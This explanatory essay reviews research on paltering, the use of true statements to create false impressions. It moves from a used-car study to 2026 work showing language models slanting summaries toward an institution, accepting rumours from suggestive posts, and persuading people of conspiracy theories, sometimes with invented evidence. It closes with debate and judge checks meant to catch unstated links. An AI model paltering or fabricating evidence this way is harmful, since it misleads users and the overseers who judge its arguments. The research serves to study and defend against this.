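Suppose you ask the seller of a used car whether it has ever had problems. The seller says it drives very smoothly and that just last week it started at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Both statements are true, but the car also failed to start twice in the past year, and a mechanic had to fix it both times.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. They asked 550 people online to imagine selling this car. Some chose between admitting the two breakdowns and lying that the car had never had problems. The others chose between admitting the breakdowns and giving the true but misleading reply. The researchers set the chance of a sale at 30% for honesty, 60% for the palter and 80% for the lie, and a sale earned a $1 bonus. Although the palter was less likely than the lie to earn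 the bonus, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. People also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie (4.05 against 2.12 out of 7).

Because the researchers set the odds of a sale, the experiment shows how willing people are to palter but not how well paltering works. One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the data for this paper. In it, three of the other four authors say Gino had no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth did not know.

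A buyer who notices that the seller hasn't answered can ask again and insist on a yes or no. The seller must then admit the breakdowns, refuse to answer or tell a lie that a mechanic's records could expose. Cross-examination lets a debater press an opponent in the same way.

Language models can slant true information without anyone telling them to mislead. In *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), 12 model configurations received three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Each wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to enrol. The models hardly ever dropped an unfavourable fact. But when they wrote for the institution, a favourable fact was 4 to 17 percentage points more likely to come before an unfavourable one. The net share of mentions worded in the institution's favour also rose by 15 to 30 points. For instance,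 a maximum of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Someone checking such a summary for false statements or omissions would find none. However, these scores don't measure what readers conclude from the summaries.

### Rumours that no post established

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice a missing link. For each of 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter, 14 models read a series of posts that suggested the rumour without presenting it as fact. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 14 models, wrote the posts and checked that they agreed with records of the event. The models first reported what they concluded from the posts and then said whether the posts supported the rumour.

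Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. The exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 42.4%, and the small Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%.

One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts mentioned Merabet early in their account of the attack and later reported his death. These facts don't show who died first, and the gunmen had killed eleven people before him. Hu and colleagues describe a model that still accepted the rumour in all five runs, after reporting a confidence of 0.92 in its reading of the posts.

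Further review helped little. A majority vote of five runs still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. Another model, given the posts and the five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All the reviewers relied on the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence. Asking two of the smaller models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept a rumour, perhaps because they used the extra steps to elaborate the story instead of testing it.

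Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so a model that accepted one may have been right about the event, but it still concluded more than the posts established. None of the 14 models was among the best available in late 2026, and stronger models may do better.

### Checking for direct support

A judge looking for a bad link can't tell whether a post supports a conclusion by measuring how persuasive it is, because good evidence is persuasive too. Hu and colleagues tested six models and found that removing the most influential post reversed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a post chosen at random. But when the researchers wrote posts that did establish a conclusion, the models responded to individual posts in much the same way as they did to misleading ones.

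Hu and colleagues then used a model to check whether each post, if accurate, would guarantee that the conclusion was true. For example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but all of these can happen at an open airport. A post quoting an official closure notice would establish the closure if the quotation was accurate. When the posts as a whole promoted a conclusion but none directly supported it, the judging model received a warning and could answer "uncertain".

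In tests with four open-weight models, the warning raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, but much of this improvement may have come from accepting fewer claims of every kind. The test set contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. The best score with the warning was 76.8%. Hu and colleagues recognise that future tests need to distinguish better checking from a general reluctance to accept claims.

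The check also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims in the version with real names, compared with 6% of the rumours. By design, it examines one post at a time, so it misses conclusions that several posts establish together. Showing that a plane descended rapidly, for example, requires at least two altitude readings from different times. In the terms used for proof protocols, the check improves soundness but considerably reduces completeness.

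### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People face the same difficulty in conversation, where they have little time to check anything. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

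The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

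When the model could lie, the truth was no more persuasive than falsehood on average. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. But the truth more often changed people's minds by a very large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

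Training models to be truthful is one proposed remedy for AI deception, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that a system restricted to true statements could still mislead by choosing which ones to make. The third experiment supports both the remedy and the warning. When the model was told to use only true claims, its ability to raise belief in conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to lower belief stayed almost the same. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, which lowered belief by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect.

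Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, since the model could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. A few of its claims were also false, but they probably explain little of the effect, because even the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by about five points. The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. However, the model had a similar effect on both groups when it argued against the theories, which suggests that the groups were about equally persuadable.

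Corrections worked well. After the model had argued for a theory, participants were told that it might have lied, and a new copy of GPT-4o went through its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a model that had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions. People misled outside an experiment seldom get such help. Listing false claims would also help less if the argument had misled people without making any.

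The fourth experiment tested newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory changed what they were willing to post much more than hearing the case for it, even where the two had similar effects on belief. People may need more confidence to repeat a claim in public than to believe it.

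### Why more claims persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published in *Science*, suggests what makes these conversations effective. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

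The number of such claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more attitude change. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, and it worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values.

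About 81% of all the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for information. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

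Newer experiments by some of the same researchers give stronger evidence that volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models were more persuasive than champion debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, which cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other party had lied. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

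A judge should therefore not treat a large number of facts as a sign that a case is sound. Limiting the length of arguments gives the judge fewer claims to check and reduces the advantage of volume. DeepMind's researchers needed a similar limit to stop critics from winning through wordiness. But neither of the political studies measured whether the accurate claims supported the position they accompanied, and changing one's mind about a policy is not in itself an error. The conspiracy experiment that used only true claims is better evidence that people accept weak links between facts and conclusions.

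### Which checks cover the link

An unstated link is hard to check because there is no statement to look up. For example, the argument about Merabet needs the premise that nobody died before him, and once someone states that premise, anyone can compare it with the record. Recursive debate requires debaters to state such links, because their sub-claims must together imply the conclusion. In free-form debate, nobody has to state them, and a true but irrelevant fact can persuade the judge, as happened with the Llama judges.

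| Check | Does it cover the claims? | Does it cover the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking each statement | Yes | No |
| Confirming that quotations are genuine | Only that the source contains the words | No |
| Telling a model to use only true claims | Mostly | No |
| Asking whether any one item establishes the conclusion | No | Yes, but it rejects conclusions that depend on several items |
| Spot-checking a record under an agreed rule | Yes, by sampling | The rule settles it in advance |
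| Letting an opponent dispute any claim or inference | Yes | Yes, if the opponent can find the gap and explain it to the judge |
| Checking a formal proof in Lean | Yes, within the formal statement | Yes, at every step |

Discounting selected evidence also helps with the link. An account could mention Merabet early and report his death whether he died first or last, so these statements are little evidence for the rumour.

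All these checks concern the conclusion in dispute. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a judge who reaches the correct verdict on that conclusion can still form false beliefs about other things from the arguments.
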